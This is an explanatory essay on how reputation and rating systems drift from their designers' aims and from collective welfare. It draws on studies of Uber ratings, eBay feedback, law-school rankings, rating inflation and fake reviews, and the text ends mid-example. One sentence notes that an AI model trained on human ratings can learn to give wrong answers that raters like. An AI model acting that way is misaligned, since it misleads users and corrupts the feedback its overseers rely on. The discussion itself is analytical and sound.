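# Systems that maximise reputation scores, and how they diverge from collective welfare and their designers' intentions

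## How a scoring system can pursue goals its designers did not choose

A scoring system is a set of people, software and rules that together produce scores and attach consequences to them. For example, after a trip booked through Uber, the passenger can give the driver one to five stars, and the company averages these ratings into the driver's score. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) quotes a 2018 press account according to which drivers on some of Uber's services risked "deactivation", the loss of access to the app, if their score fell below 4.6. Drivers and passengers are participants, people whose actions or judgments feed the system. Uber is the operator, the body that runs the system and profits from it. The same account mentions drivers who put up with bad behaviour from passengers because they fear a retaliatory review. Uber presumably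 wanted polite and careful drivers, but it also got some frightened ones, and the average rating does not distinguish between them.

Reputation systems spread with online trade. *On the ethical and political agency of online reputation systems* (Wilson and De Paoli, 2019) points out that an online buyer does not know whether a stranger is who he claims to be, has the goods, or will still be there next week. Word of mouth used to settle such questions. Ratings replace it with a number based on many other strangers' experiences. Credit scores, which are older than the web, do a similar job for lenders. More recently, social media companies have begun to rank posts by how people react to them, and AI companies have begun to train models on people's judgments of their answers.

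### Reputation in place of inspection

In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of Code for America's *Beyond Transparency* (2013), the technology publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly argued that governments should copy the ride-hailing companies. He complained that ordinary regulation checks whether people followed the rules but seldom whether the rules achieved anything. He wanted laws to specify outcomes, such as safety or health, and officials to revise the detailed rules as freely as programmers revise code. His "algorithmic regulation" has four parts: a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, rules that adjust to new data, and a periodic deeper check on whether the rules are right. His best existing example was central banks, which state their goals for the economy, publish the measurements and adjust the money supply.

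O'Reilly used taxis as an example of what could change. Cities regulate taxis to protect passengers, but he thought they did it poorly. Uber asks every passenger to rate the driver, and drivers who give poor service lose their place. He wrote that no amount of official rules could match reputation at "ensuring a superb customer experience", and that on services where private individuals drove each other, reputation had completely replaced regulation, "seemingly with no ill effect". He gave no data for either claim beyond what users could attest. He did see dangers, including that officials would find new uses for data collected for one purpose. He asked governments to keep the data open to audit and to measure results against the original goal.

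The critic Evgeny Morozov, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, traced this idea to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisations, and in particular to Stafford Beer, who had wanted to run a socialist economy by gathering data from everywhere and acting on it at once. Boing Boing's *Rules for trusting "black boxes" in algorithmic control systems* (2016) lists four tests that O'Reilly later proposed for trusting an algorithm whose workings are secret. One is whether the goals of the algorithm's creators match those of its consumers. In the taxi example he had more or less assumed that they would.

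### Machines with people for parts

Cristianini and Scantamburlo, then both at the University of Bristol, asked what building O'Reilly's proposal would require and found that most of the parts were already in use. They start from the social machine, a machine in which people carry out some of the subtasks. On an assembly line, for example, each worker repeats a set operation, workers are largely interchangeable, and none of them needs to understand the finished product. A post office or a bank works in much the same way.

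In these older examples someone hands out instructions, but other social machines work while their participants pursue their own aims. The ESP game, an online guessing game from the early 2000s, showed two strangers the same picture and rewarded them when they typed the same word. Since they could not communicate, the best strategy was to type the most obvious description, and so the players produced accurate labels for images. Its inventors, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, estimated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month. The players wanted to win, and they did not need to know that the machine as a whole was producing labels.

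Cristianini and Scantamburlo use the term "autonomous social machine" for a social machine that pursues a goal none of its participants controls. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) distinguishes being autonomous from being goal-driven. A system is autonomous if its internal state and its past dealings with the environment determine what it does next. It is goal-driven if its choices do better than random ones at bringing about some outcome. Neither condition requires the system to have invented its goal. An eel heading for the Sargasso Sea chooses its movements along the way without having chosen its destination. Likewise, a company can give a video site's recommender the goal of increasing advertising revenue, and the recommender then learns from millions of clicks which video to show each user. The system also needs no consciousness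 or desire, since "goal" here means only the outcome its choices tend to bring about.

Scores serve as the readings in a control loop. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the boiler on or off according to the gap. In Uber's case, the readings come from passengers' stars and the sensors in the driver's phone, the target is the minimum rating, and an incentive, the threat of deactivation, replaces the switch. Unlike a boiler, a driver thinks about how to raise the number and may find ways that nobody planned for. The method depends on people adapting like this. Cristianini and Scantamburlo concluded that such a machine acts to maximise its own utility, "whose alignment with collective utility should not be taken for granted". Their other worries included that feedback would magnify small differences between people and that publishing a formula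 would help people game it. They had China's local experiments with social credit in mind.

The 2021 paper identifies a system's goal using Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". By this maxim, if lenders adopted credit scores to speed up their decisions, and the scores ended up changing how consumers behave, then regulating consumers is a purpose of the system, even if its designers did not intend it. The maxim is a useful reminder not to rely on mission statements, but taken literally it goes too far, since it would make exhaust fumes a purpose of buses. The paper's own wording, "the net effect of a system's choices", is more careful, but those choices have many effects, and the wording does not settle which of them is the goal.

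Asking what would change a system's choices helps to distinguish its goal from a side effect. Suppose a recommender shows videos that hold viewers' attention and also make them angry. It would drop the videos if they stopped holding attention, but would keep showing them if they held attention just as well without causing anger. Attention is then the system objective, the quantity that the system's choices actually increase, and anger is a side effect, possibly a serious one.

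### Objective, intention and welfare

The system objective can differ from the designer's intention, and both can differ from collective welfare, which is how well off everyone affected is, taken together. Uber's designers may have intended good service, while the system's choices may increase the number of paid trips. Collective welfare also depends on what happens to the driver who loses an income after a run of unfair ratings, and to other people on the road.

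Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, name these gaps. Direct alignment means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. They illustrate the difference with two stories about a man called Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. In the first, he is dismayed to find that it increases political polarisation. In the second, he finds out and does not change course. The software, the polarisation and the harm to society are the same in both stories, but direct alignment fails only in the first, where the result is not what Mark wanted.

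The remedy depends on whether Mark minds what his system does. If he does, he needs a better objective and has every reason to look for one. Direct alignment can still fail, because he may misjudge what he wants, state it badly, or not foresee how the system will carry it out. Another of Korinek and Balwit's characters, Ted, leaves race out of the data for his résumé screener and still gets racially biased decisions, because the software picks up on names, addresses and schools. Better engineering might help Ted, but it will not solve the problem if Mark does not mind the harm. His system then imposes an externality, a cost on people who never agreed to it and are not compensated, and the pressure to change has to come from laws, social norms or markets.

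Collective welfare is the hardest of these ideas to define, because there is more than one way to combine the well-being of different people. Imagine a rating rule that leaves two drivers with well-being of 9 and 1, and another that leaves both at 4. A utilitarian prefers the first rule because its total is higher, 10 to 8, while a follower of John Rawls prefers the second because the worst-off driver does better. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under some mild-looking conditions, no general method can turn everyone's rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. Nearly everyone would rather save lives than not, and a system that goes against such near-universal preferences is socially misaligned on any reasonable account. The claim that a scoring system harms collective welfare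 is thus most secure when it does not depend on how well-being is combined.

The phrase "reputation-maximising system" adds a confusion of its own, because it covers three different situations:

- People maximise their own scores, as drivers do with their stars.
- An operator maximises some quantity built on scores, such as sales on a marketplace that puts well-rated sellers first.
- A company has people rate an AI model's answers and trains the model to earn high ratings.

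What can go wrong depends on who is maximising the score. Drivers can learn to please passengers without driving any better. An operator can increase its sales while its ratings become less informative. A model can learn to give wrong answers that raters like. The first two problems often occur together, since Uber's business relies on its drivers' efforts to keep their ratings up.

### What happens to a measure when people aim at it

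Operators usually measure a proxy for what they care about, a quantity that is easier to observe and that they hope rises and falls with it. O'Reilly's chapter in Beyond Transparency gives an example from Google search. If someone clicks on a result and does not come back, or comes back much later, Google takes this as a sign that the page was useful. A quick return counts against the page. This is a sensible guess about satisfaction, but it is less reliable because the owners of web pages care where they rank.

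In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A short calculation shows how this can happen even if nobody cheats.

A worker has 10 hours to divide between quality, q, and appearance, g. In this example, the work is worth 2√q to customers, so each extra hour of quality adds less than the one before, and appearance adds nothing. The score is 2√q + 2k√g, where k is how strongly appearance affects the score. Extra time raises the score at a rate of 1/√q if spent on quality and k/√g if spent on appearance. A worker who wants the highest score shifts time between the two until these rates are equal, which is when g/q = k².

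| k | Hours on quality | Hours on appearance | Best score | Real value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 14.1 | 2.8 |

The score more than doubles from the first row to the last, while the real value falls by more than half. The two numbers multiply to 40 in every row (before rounding), so the score is inversely proportional to the real value. An operator who watches only the score would see steady improvement.

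The harm is greater if the operator removes low scorers. With k at 2, a worker who spends all 10 hours on quality scores 6.3 and a colleague who maximises the score gets 14.1, so the better worker is removed first. With k at 0.1, however, the score-maximiser spends about six minutes on appearance and customers lose roughly half a percent of the value, so an imperfect proxy can be good enough. The damage depends on how much appearance affects the score and on whether appearance really is worthless, since passengers may well enjoy friendly chat.

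The worker in the example is gaming the score, that is, raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. Gaming is one form of what sociologists call reactivity, in which people and organisations change what they do because someone measures them. Reactivity also includes real improvement, as when a school teaches better because of a ranking. The standard study is Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity*, which examines U.S. News & World Report's rankings of American law schools. It is the main evidence that Cristianini and Scantamburlo offer for drifting proxies. University rankings were meant to make institutions more accountable to the public. Schools responded by changing how they selected students, spent money and organised work to improve their rank. Some hired "ranking managers" and manipulated internal rules. Espeland and Sauder attribute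 part of this to commensuration, the translation of different qualities into a single quantity, which makes it easy for a school to neglect whatever its rank leaves out.

The study relied heavily on interviews, so it is good evidence that schools changed their behaviour and why, but weaker evidence of how much worse off students were as a result. Later events support its findings about the schools' behaviour. Bagby's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott* reported that more than 20 law schools had announced they would stop supplying data. One of their complaints was that the ranking pushed schools to award financial aid for high test scores instead of need, which favours wealthy students. By their own account, the score pulled them away from something they valued, but they had their own reasons to dislike being ranked, so their account is not conclusive.

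The boycott, which began with Yale and Harvard in 2022, grew to more than 60 schools, and U.S. News changed its method so that it no longer needed their cooperation (Bloomberg Government, *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time*, 2026). The 2026 formula gives 33% of the weight to employment, 25% to passing the bar exam, 5% to entrance test scores and 4% to college grades (Above the Law, *End of an Era*, 2026). A job and a licence to practise are surely closer to what a law student wants from a school than the test scores of other students, so k in the calculation above has probably gone down.

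Employment figures helped Stanford pass Yale in 2026. Bloomberg Government gives them as 98.4% of 199 graduates at Stanford and 96.2% of 215 at Yale, which leaves about three Stanford graduates and eight Yale graduates without a qualifying job or further study. When so few people can help decide first place, a dean has a strong reason to find something for each of them. In the past, U.S. News and the American Bar Association had to tighten their rules so that a job in a beauty salon would not count the same as one in a law firm. Sauder, in an interview in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), described "a continual game" in which the magazine improves the measure and schools find new ways around it.

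A rank is also a relative score. If every school improves equally, no school moves up, and better measurement cannot change that. Cristianini and Scantamburlo warn that a reward for being in, say, the top 10% makes the target drift upwards as everyone chases it, and that people can end up working against their own long-term good because stopping alone would put them at a disadvantage. Their example is academics who publish more and more papers because appointments and funding depend on the count.

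The summary of O'Reilly's proposal lists clear outcomes, measurement and adjustment. It is a little unfair to him because it omits the fourth part, a periodic check on whether the rules still work, which is meant to catch a proxy that no longer tracks its goal. But the check only helps if someone carries it out and has a reason to act on the result. U.S. News overhauled its formula after dozens of schools had withdrawn from its rankings.

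### Who set the target?

One objection to describing a scoring system as an autonomous agent is that it moves attention away from the firm that chose the target and earns money from it. Uber's threshold, for example, was picked by someone at the company and did not emerge from the interactions of millions of participants. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) give the principle behind this objection in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. Technology shapes which choices are open to people, so its designers bear some responsibility for the result, which they can partly foresee. Even Cristianini and Scantamburlo grant that whoever sets the rules for calculating a score can steer the people in the database.

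Cristianini and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that an operator often cannot steer the behaviour that emerges from its system. The executives of a social network may sincerely want less outrageous content, but they would need to give individual users incentives that add up to the right behaviour overall, and no general method for doing this exists. Game theorists have solved special cases, such as auctions, where they can design the rules so that selfish bidding produces a chosen result. Outside those cases, designers change a rule and wait to see what happens. Cristianini and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to keep fake news off a system it cannot steer, but also whether it is reasonable to let such a system operate at all.

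Wilson and De Paoli take a middle position. They accept that a reputation system has derived agency, because its designers built it to encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest. But they attribute its unintended effects to the combination of users, software and habits, so a small design change may not remove them, and designers may have to rebuild the system from scratch.

The reply seems right about prediction and control, but it answers less of the objection than it may appear to. An operator who cannot foresee what a target will lead to still chooses the target and how severe the consequences are, and can change either, as U.S. News eventually did. Ignorance is a fair excuse at first, but a weaker one once the effects are known. An operator that sees the effects and keeps the target has moved from the first of Korinek and Balwit's stories about Mark to the second.

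## Why seller ratings in online marketplaces rise and tell buyers less

An online buyer usually pays before the goods arrive, so the seller can take the money and send worse goods than promised, or nothing. The economist Steven Tadelis, who has worked at eBay, gives an example in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. A buyer values an item at $25 and pays $15 for it, and the seller spends $5 on shipping. An honest sale leaves each of them $10 better off, but a seller who ships nothing makes $15. If the two will never deal again, the buyer should pay only if at least 60% of sellers are honest, since a 60% chance of gaining $10 balances a 40% chance of losing $15.

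The prospect of a second sale can give a dishonest seller a reason to behave well. Suppose the buyer will return next month only if the first sale goes well. The seller can cheat now for $15, or behave well now for $10 and cheat next month for $15. Behaving well is more profitable if the seller values a dollar next month at more than a third of a dollar today. Public ratings create the same incentive when every buyer is a stranger, because each buyer can see how the seller treated earlier buyers.

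Buyers pay more for a good record. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for the lots sold under his usual name. Tadelis describes a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which eBay sellers' weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after their first negative rating. Some of those sellers might have lost customers anyway if their service was getting worse, but the postcard experiment avoids this problem because the same dealer sold both sets of cards.

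### Better service or lower standards?

Ratings inform buyers only if good and bad sellers receive different ones. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. After each job, the employer gives the worker one to five stars on six qualities, including skill and communication, and the worker's score for the job is a weighted average of these. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. The paper gives the period as six years, although its charts run from 2007 to 2016. The average score rose from 3.74 to 4.85, with almost half of the increase in 2007 alone.

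Ratings may have risen because workers improved or because the site became better at matching them with employers. The rise could also be reputation inflation, in which ratings go up because raters lower their standards, not because service improves. To tell the two apart, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of employer satisfaction, preferably one that employers had less reason to inflate, and they found two.

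The marketplace's operator had begun asking employers whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among the employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Employers almost never gave a good private answer and a bad public score.

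These answers show that public scores were too high, but not whether they were becoming more inflated. To test this, Filippas and colleagues compared how the public and private scores changed over time. From June 2014, the private question asked employers how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months, the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly, even though the same employers were rating the same jobs. If better service had pushed up the public scores, the private ones should have risen too. The changes were small and covered less than a year, so this comparison cannot explain the rise since 2007.

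The text of employers' reviews goes back much further. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on reviews from a short early period to predict star ratings from the words. They then applied it to later reviews to estimate how many stars an early employer would have given with the same words. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. Warmer reviews therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase, and the other 0.61, about two-thirds, is inflation. Taking all versions of their model together, they estimate that inflation accounts for more than half of the increase.

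They also compared the scores given with identical sentences over time, without using a model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Scores given with common words of praise rose too, though they had less room to rise.

The written reviews were probably inflated as well. One employer praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If employers were using stronger praise for the same work, the predicted average is too high and the estimate understates the true inflation. But if employers in 2015 used "terrible" for milder failings than employers in 2008 did, the apparent inflation is partly a change in vocabulary. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of it, because the private scores do not depend on words. A change in who uses the site is also unlikely to explain it, because scores rose in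 much the same way for first-time employers, first-time workers, cheap jobs and expensive ones.

Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out durable goods and a site for local services. But Filippas and colleagues had detailed transaction data for only one marketplace, and in the 2022 version of *Reputation Inflation* they attribute much of the rise to inflation in that marketplace alone. Better service could explain more of the increase elsewhere.

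Inflation makes ratings less informative because no employer can give more than five stars, so scores bunch at the top. A perfect score put a job in the top third when a third of jobs earned one, but when 85% do, it only rules out the bottom 15%. Employers can then no longer use the stars to tell an excellent worker from an acceptable one. Inflation would do little harm if every score rose by the same amount, because buyers could subtract the difference.

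### Why the scores keep going up

Fear of retaliation is one reason raters are lenient. Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could leave negative ratings for each other. Tadelis describes research by Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels on sales where both sides did so. In most of these, the seller's rating came on the same day as the buyer's or the day after, which looks like revenge. eBay then stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. Buyers' anonymous scores for sellers improved afterwards, and sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, so some sellers seem to have started trying harder.

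Other sites still let both sides rate each other but reveal the ratings at the same time, so that neither side can respond to the other's rating. Filippas and colleagues cite an experiment in which Airbnb's switch to simultaneous ratings reduced the share of five-star reviews by only 1.2%. The labour market they studied had revealed ratings simultaneously from the start, and its scores rose anyway. Workers there could still retaliate by complaining or refusing to work for the employer again. The 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation* mentions surveys by the market's operator in which some employers said they feared retaliation, but others said they did not want to harm the worker.

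In March 2015 the operator began to publish each worker's average private score, a change that helps to separate fear from kindness as reasons for lenient ratings. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which score. Employers who only feared an angry worker therefore had no new reason to be lenient, but those who did not want to damage the worker's prospects did, because the private score now affected them.

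Private scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. The gap between the private score and the score predicted from the text widened by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, a small effect that grew from month to month. In 2019, Filippas and colleagues projected that at that rate the average would reach the maximum in about seven years, although the increase would presumably slow as more employers reached the top of the scale.

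The evidence for kindness is only suggestive, because the operator published everyone's scores at once, leaving no comparison group whose scores stayed private. Filippas and colleagues also acknowledge that workers may have begun asking employers for good private scores, or offering to make up for a bad job in exchange for them. Under either explanation, employers became less candid once their answers had consequences for workers. This is a problem for designers of rating systems, because ratings discipline sellers only if they have consequences.

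Kindness explains why ratings are high, but explaining why they keep rising also requires a feedback loop, in which scores change behaviour and that behaviour changes later scores. In early 2007, an employer who gave a worker four stars was giving an above-average score. By 2016 the average was 4.85, and four stars would have made the worker look bad. Employers who wanted to do no harm now had to give five, which raised the average further and made 4.5 look worse. The loop depends on raters having in mind a person whom a bad score would hurt. Amazon customers rating products do not, and one study that Filippas and colleagues cite found that average product reviews there became more negative over time.

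Filippas and colleagues' model supports only part of this explanation. Ratings in the model are either good or bad, and an employer rates a bad job honestly if the satisfaction of telling the truth outweighs their concern for the worker, which equals some share of the pay the worker would lose. Suppose that half of workers succeed at 90% of their jobs and the other half at 50%, and that a success is worth $100. If every employer is honest, a bad rating lowers the worker's next payment by about $19. If almost no employer is honest, the loss is only about $13, because a worker with a good rating may well have failed too.

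In the model, the penalty for a bad rating shrinks as lying spreads, and lying eventually stops spreading. This fits the quick early rise in scores and their later levelling off. But the shrinking penalty contradicts the claim that a given low score hurts workers more and more. That claim can hold only on a scale with intermediate scores, where a score that was good a few years ago can become a bad one.

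### An operator paid by commission

Operators can act against rating inflation because they decide how to collect and display ratings and how hard to look for fakes. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) ask whether an operator that earns a commission on every sale would want accurate ratings.

In their model, good sellers deliver and bad sellers do not. The operator gives each seller a good or a bad label, with some errors:

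- α is the probability that a good seller gets the good label.
- β is the probability that a bad seller gets the good label.
- r, which lies between 0 and 1, is what the buyer and the seller each gain when a good seller makes a sale.

A purchase from a bad seller costs the buyer 1 and gives the seller 1. Sellers pay a commission, c, on each sale. Perfect labels would mean α = 1 and β = 0.

Let ξ be the share of sellers who are good, and consider a buyer who sees a bad label. Out of all visits, a fraction (1−α)ξ lead to a good seller with a bad label, and a fraction (1−β)(1−ξ) lead to a bad seller with a bad label. The buyer breaks even on average when r(1−α)ξ = (1−β)(1−ξ). Solving for ξ gives

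ξ* = (1−β) / (r(1−α) + (1−β)).

The market settles at this share because sellers imitate whoever earns more. Above ξ*, buyers purchase regardless of the label, and cheating spreads because bad sellers make more per sale. Below ξ*, buyers purchase only when they see a good label. Good sellers get that label more often, so their share grows if α(r−c) > β(1−c). Otherwise, the labels protect good sellers too little, so cheating takes over and buyers stop purchasing.

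At ξ* itself, a buyer who sees a bad label expects neither to gain nor to lose. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin assume that such a buyer purchases half the time. A good seller then makes a sale on (1+α)/2 of visits and a bad seller on (1+β)/2. With r = 0.85 and α = 0.9, raising β has these effects:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sellers who are good | 91% | 85% |
| Visits that end in a sale | 91.5% | 92.1% |
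| Buyer's expected gain per visit | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The operator's commission, which is the system objective here, rises by about 0.6%, while buyers lose about 16% of their gain. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin also study a version in which the operator must pay to change the labels' accuracy. The starting values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, represent the accuracy of honest but unimproved user ratings. For many values of r, the operator earns most by paying to raise both numbers, which gives more bad sellers a good label.

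The increase in sales depends heavily on the assumption that undecided buyers purchase half the time. If c is 0.45 and β is 0.1, a good seller earns 0.38 per visit at ξ* and a bad seller only 0.30. The share of good sellers should therefore grow until it passes ξ*. All buyers then purchase, bad sellers earn more, and the share falls back. It would hover around ξ*, with buyers purchasing despite a bad label just often enough for both kinds of seller to earn the same on average. This is about 67% of the time when β is 0.1 and 36% when β is 0.5. Sales then fall from 94.4% of visits to 89.9%, so the operator loses money by blurring the labels. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin acknowledge that with a finite number of sellers, revenue depends on how long the market spends on each side of ξ*, which may change the operator's incentives. The model therefore shows that an operator can have a motive to blur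 ratings, but it is weak evidence that most operators do.

Even with their assumption, accuracy is sometimes profitable. If accuracy costs nothing, the operator always gains from recognising more good sellers, because a higher α increases both their number and their sales. If it recognises all of them (α = 1), it gains nothing by giving bad sellers good labels. If β exceeds α(r−c)/(1−c), the market collapses. With α at 0.9, this limit is about 0.65 at a commission of 0.45 but only 0.42 at a commission of 0.72, so the second column of the table would be impossible at the higher commission.

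The limit falls because commission takes a larger share of a good seller's profit than of a bad seller's. An operator that can choose its own commission tends to choose a high one, and must then pay for accurate labels to keep good sellers in business. Buyers benefit from this accuracy at the sellers' expense. When competition holds down an operator's commission, the operator has less need for accurate labels in this model, so competition may not improve ratings.

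### What eBay's records can still reveal

Buyers can learn a lot from biased ratings if they know about the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) estimated how much in *Learning from Online Ratings*, using eBay's data on sellers who made their first listing in March 2011 and a survey of 1,000 online shoppers in the United States. On average, the shoppers put the chance of a good experience at 88% with a high-quality seller and 49% with a not-so-good one, and thought 69% of new sellers were high-quality.

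Hui and colleagues then fitted a model of rating behaviour to the eBay data. In the model, buyers rate about 74% of good experiences but only about 7% of bad ones, and they are more likely to rate a sale that changes their opinion of the seller. The simulated ratings were therefore much too positive, but still useful. After 25 sales, about 17 of them rated, a buyer could identify the seller's type correctly 95% of the time, compared with 69% for a buyer who assumed that every seller was high-quality.

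Leaving aside the extra ratings from buyers who changed their minds, about 99% of a high-quality seller's ratings would be positive, compared with about 90% of a lower-quality seller's. This difference is much smaller than the difference in buyers' experiences. The share of sales left unrated is a better guide to quality, at about 34% for the better seller and about 60% for the worse one.

The simulated buyers can use this because they see every sale that went unrated. Real buyers have less information because, as Tadelis points out, eBay does not display a seller's total number of sales. The simulated buyers also combine all the evidence perfectly, and the model leaves out raters who copy earlier ratings or mark people down because of their race. The 95% is therefore better read as an estimate of the information in the full record than of what real buyers learn. It also concerns ratings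 whose bias is roughly constant. If standards were falling, as they did in the labour market, buyers used to correcting for the bias would have to keep changing the correction.

eBay holds the full record, and Chris Nosko and Tadelis tested what it could do with it. Tadelis reports that across nearly two million sellers between 2011 and 2014, the median seller had 100% positive ratings. Yet buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left negative ratings. Nosko and Tadelis therefore calculated the "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including the unrated ones.

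Suppose two sellers each have 100 sales. The first has 60 positive ratings and no negative ones, and the second has 80 positive ratings and one negative. eBay would show 100% for the first and 98.8% for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order if buyers who leave no rating are usually disappointed. Dividing positive ratings by total sales gives effective scores of 60% and 80%. Across eBay, the median effective score was 67%, and these scores varied much more between sellers than the displayed percentages did.

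In a randomised experiment, eBay ranked sellers with high effective scores higher in some buyers' search results, without showing the buyers those scores. These buyers were significantly more likely than the control group to buy on eBay again. Returning is a good sign of satisfaction, because a disappointed buyer who does not want to leave a bad rating can still stay away. But it does not fully measure collective welfare, because it leaves out the sellers who moved down the page, some of whom may have had satisfied customers who simply left no rating.

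The experiment also suggests a gap in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, which assumes that buyers keep arriving at the same rate however badly earlier purchases went. If disappointed buyers leave, an operator has a reason to protect buyers even if it cares only about commission. The strength of that reason depends on where else buyers can go and whether they blame the operator or the seller.

Tadelis argues that eBay should keep the effective score secret. If sellers knew that silence counted against them, they would pester buyers for ratings, and the score would stop measuring satisfaction. Secrecy is a reasonable defence against gaming, but it conflicts with O'Reilly's call for data open to audit. Tadelis believes that buyers can trust the operator because it wants their repeat business, but an outsider would need the data to check this. An auditor could inspect the formula without publishing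 it. The measure is already partly public, since Nosko and Tadelis described it in a 2015 paper.

Operators can also collect more informative ratings instead of correcting the ones they have. Tadelis describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon for leaving a review. The guests who responded reported more negative experiences than ordinary reviewers, so the coupon seems to have prompted reviews from people who would otherwise not have left one.

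### Fake reviews

Leniency and silence distort real customers' ratings, but sellers can also post fake reviews. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's terms, fake praise raises β, because it gives bad sellers a good label. Fake reviews are hard to measure because a competent one looks real. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier got around this by comparing reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. As Tadelis explains, a fake review costs much more if the writer has to pay for a room. Extreme ratings were more common on TripAdvisor, especially for hotels with more competitors nearby.

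That study appeared in 2014, when a person still had to write each fake review. A language model can now produce hundreds of varied and plausible reviews at almost no cost, so clumsy or repeated wording is a less reliable sign of fraud. But if the operator accepts reviews only from people who have paid, a faker must still pay for a hotel room, and most of the cost of faking remains. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied also weights each rating by the value of the job, so a worker cannot build a reputation cheaply from many tiny fake contracts.

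Determined sellers find ways around such rules. Tadelis cites a 2015 study of a centralised market that sold fake reputations to sellers on Alibaba's marketplace in China. Paying for reviews is not always fraudulent, though. Some sellers on Taobao, another Chinese marketplace, offer rebates for honest feedback, which makes sense if they expect it to be good.

Governments have also made fake reviews riskier. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from buying or selling them, including those written by AI. Britain banned them in April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. Marketplace operators decide how hard to look for fake reviews but earn commission on the sales those reviews bring in, and the British duty addresses this conflict of interest more directly.

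## How small early differences in popularity grow

A few fake reviews probably help a new seller more than an established one, because later buyers look at what earlier buyers thought. Honest early ratings may work the same way. A seller whose first two customers happen to be easy to please attracts more customers than an equally good rival whose first two were in a bad mood. Cristianini and Scantamburlo feared that scoring systems would turn small differences like this into large ones, and treated this as a problem of stability.

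Positive feedback pushes a deviation further instead of correcting it as a thermostat does, so a low score can lead to a lower one. The danger is greater if a person's score depends partly on their friends' scores. People who believe it does have a reason to avoid low scorers, who then lose opportunities and may score lower still. Cristianini and Scantamburlo quote the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer as saying that having many neighbours with bad credit can lower a German's credit rating.

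Scores might end up as unequal as wealth, with a small elite at the top. People could also get stuck in their rank, or feedback could move them abruptly between ranks. It is hard to prevent both, because a score that changes slowly protects people from sudden falls but also makes it harder to climb.

### Joining scores together

Cristianini and Scantamburlo thought several separate scores would be safer than one national score. With one score, a person's chance of getting a job could depend, for example, on what they bought or read online, and shopping and employment would then affect each other in ways nobody has explored. They pointed to flash crashes, sudden collapses in financial markets, as a warning. They gave no model, but a simple calculation shows how merging scores could cause trouble.

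Suppose a person has a job score and a shopping score, and 60% of any fall in either one carries over to the next month. A 10-point fall shrinks to 6 points, then 3.6, then 2.2, and soon disappears. Now suppose that each score also picks up half of the other's fall. If the job score falls by 10 points, a month later it is down 6 points and the shopping score is down 5. Both are down about 6 points after two months and 6.7 after three, and from then on the gap grows by about 10% a month, because 60% and 50% add up to more than 100%. If each score picked up only 30% of the other's fall, the gap would still close. Two stable scores can therefore become unstable when an operator joins them, but only if the link is strong enough. (A related question arises when a lender retrains a model on borrowers who have adapted to the old one.)

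### Pólya's urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process in which early luck has lasting effects. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first few draws might go like this:

| Draw | Chance of red | Ball drawn | Red balls afterwards | Blue balls afterwards |
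| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | red | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | red | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | blue | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | red | 4 | 2 |

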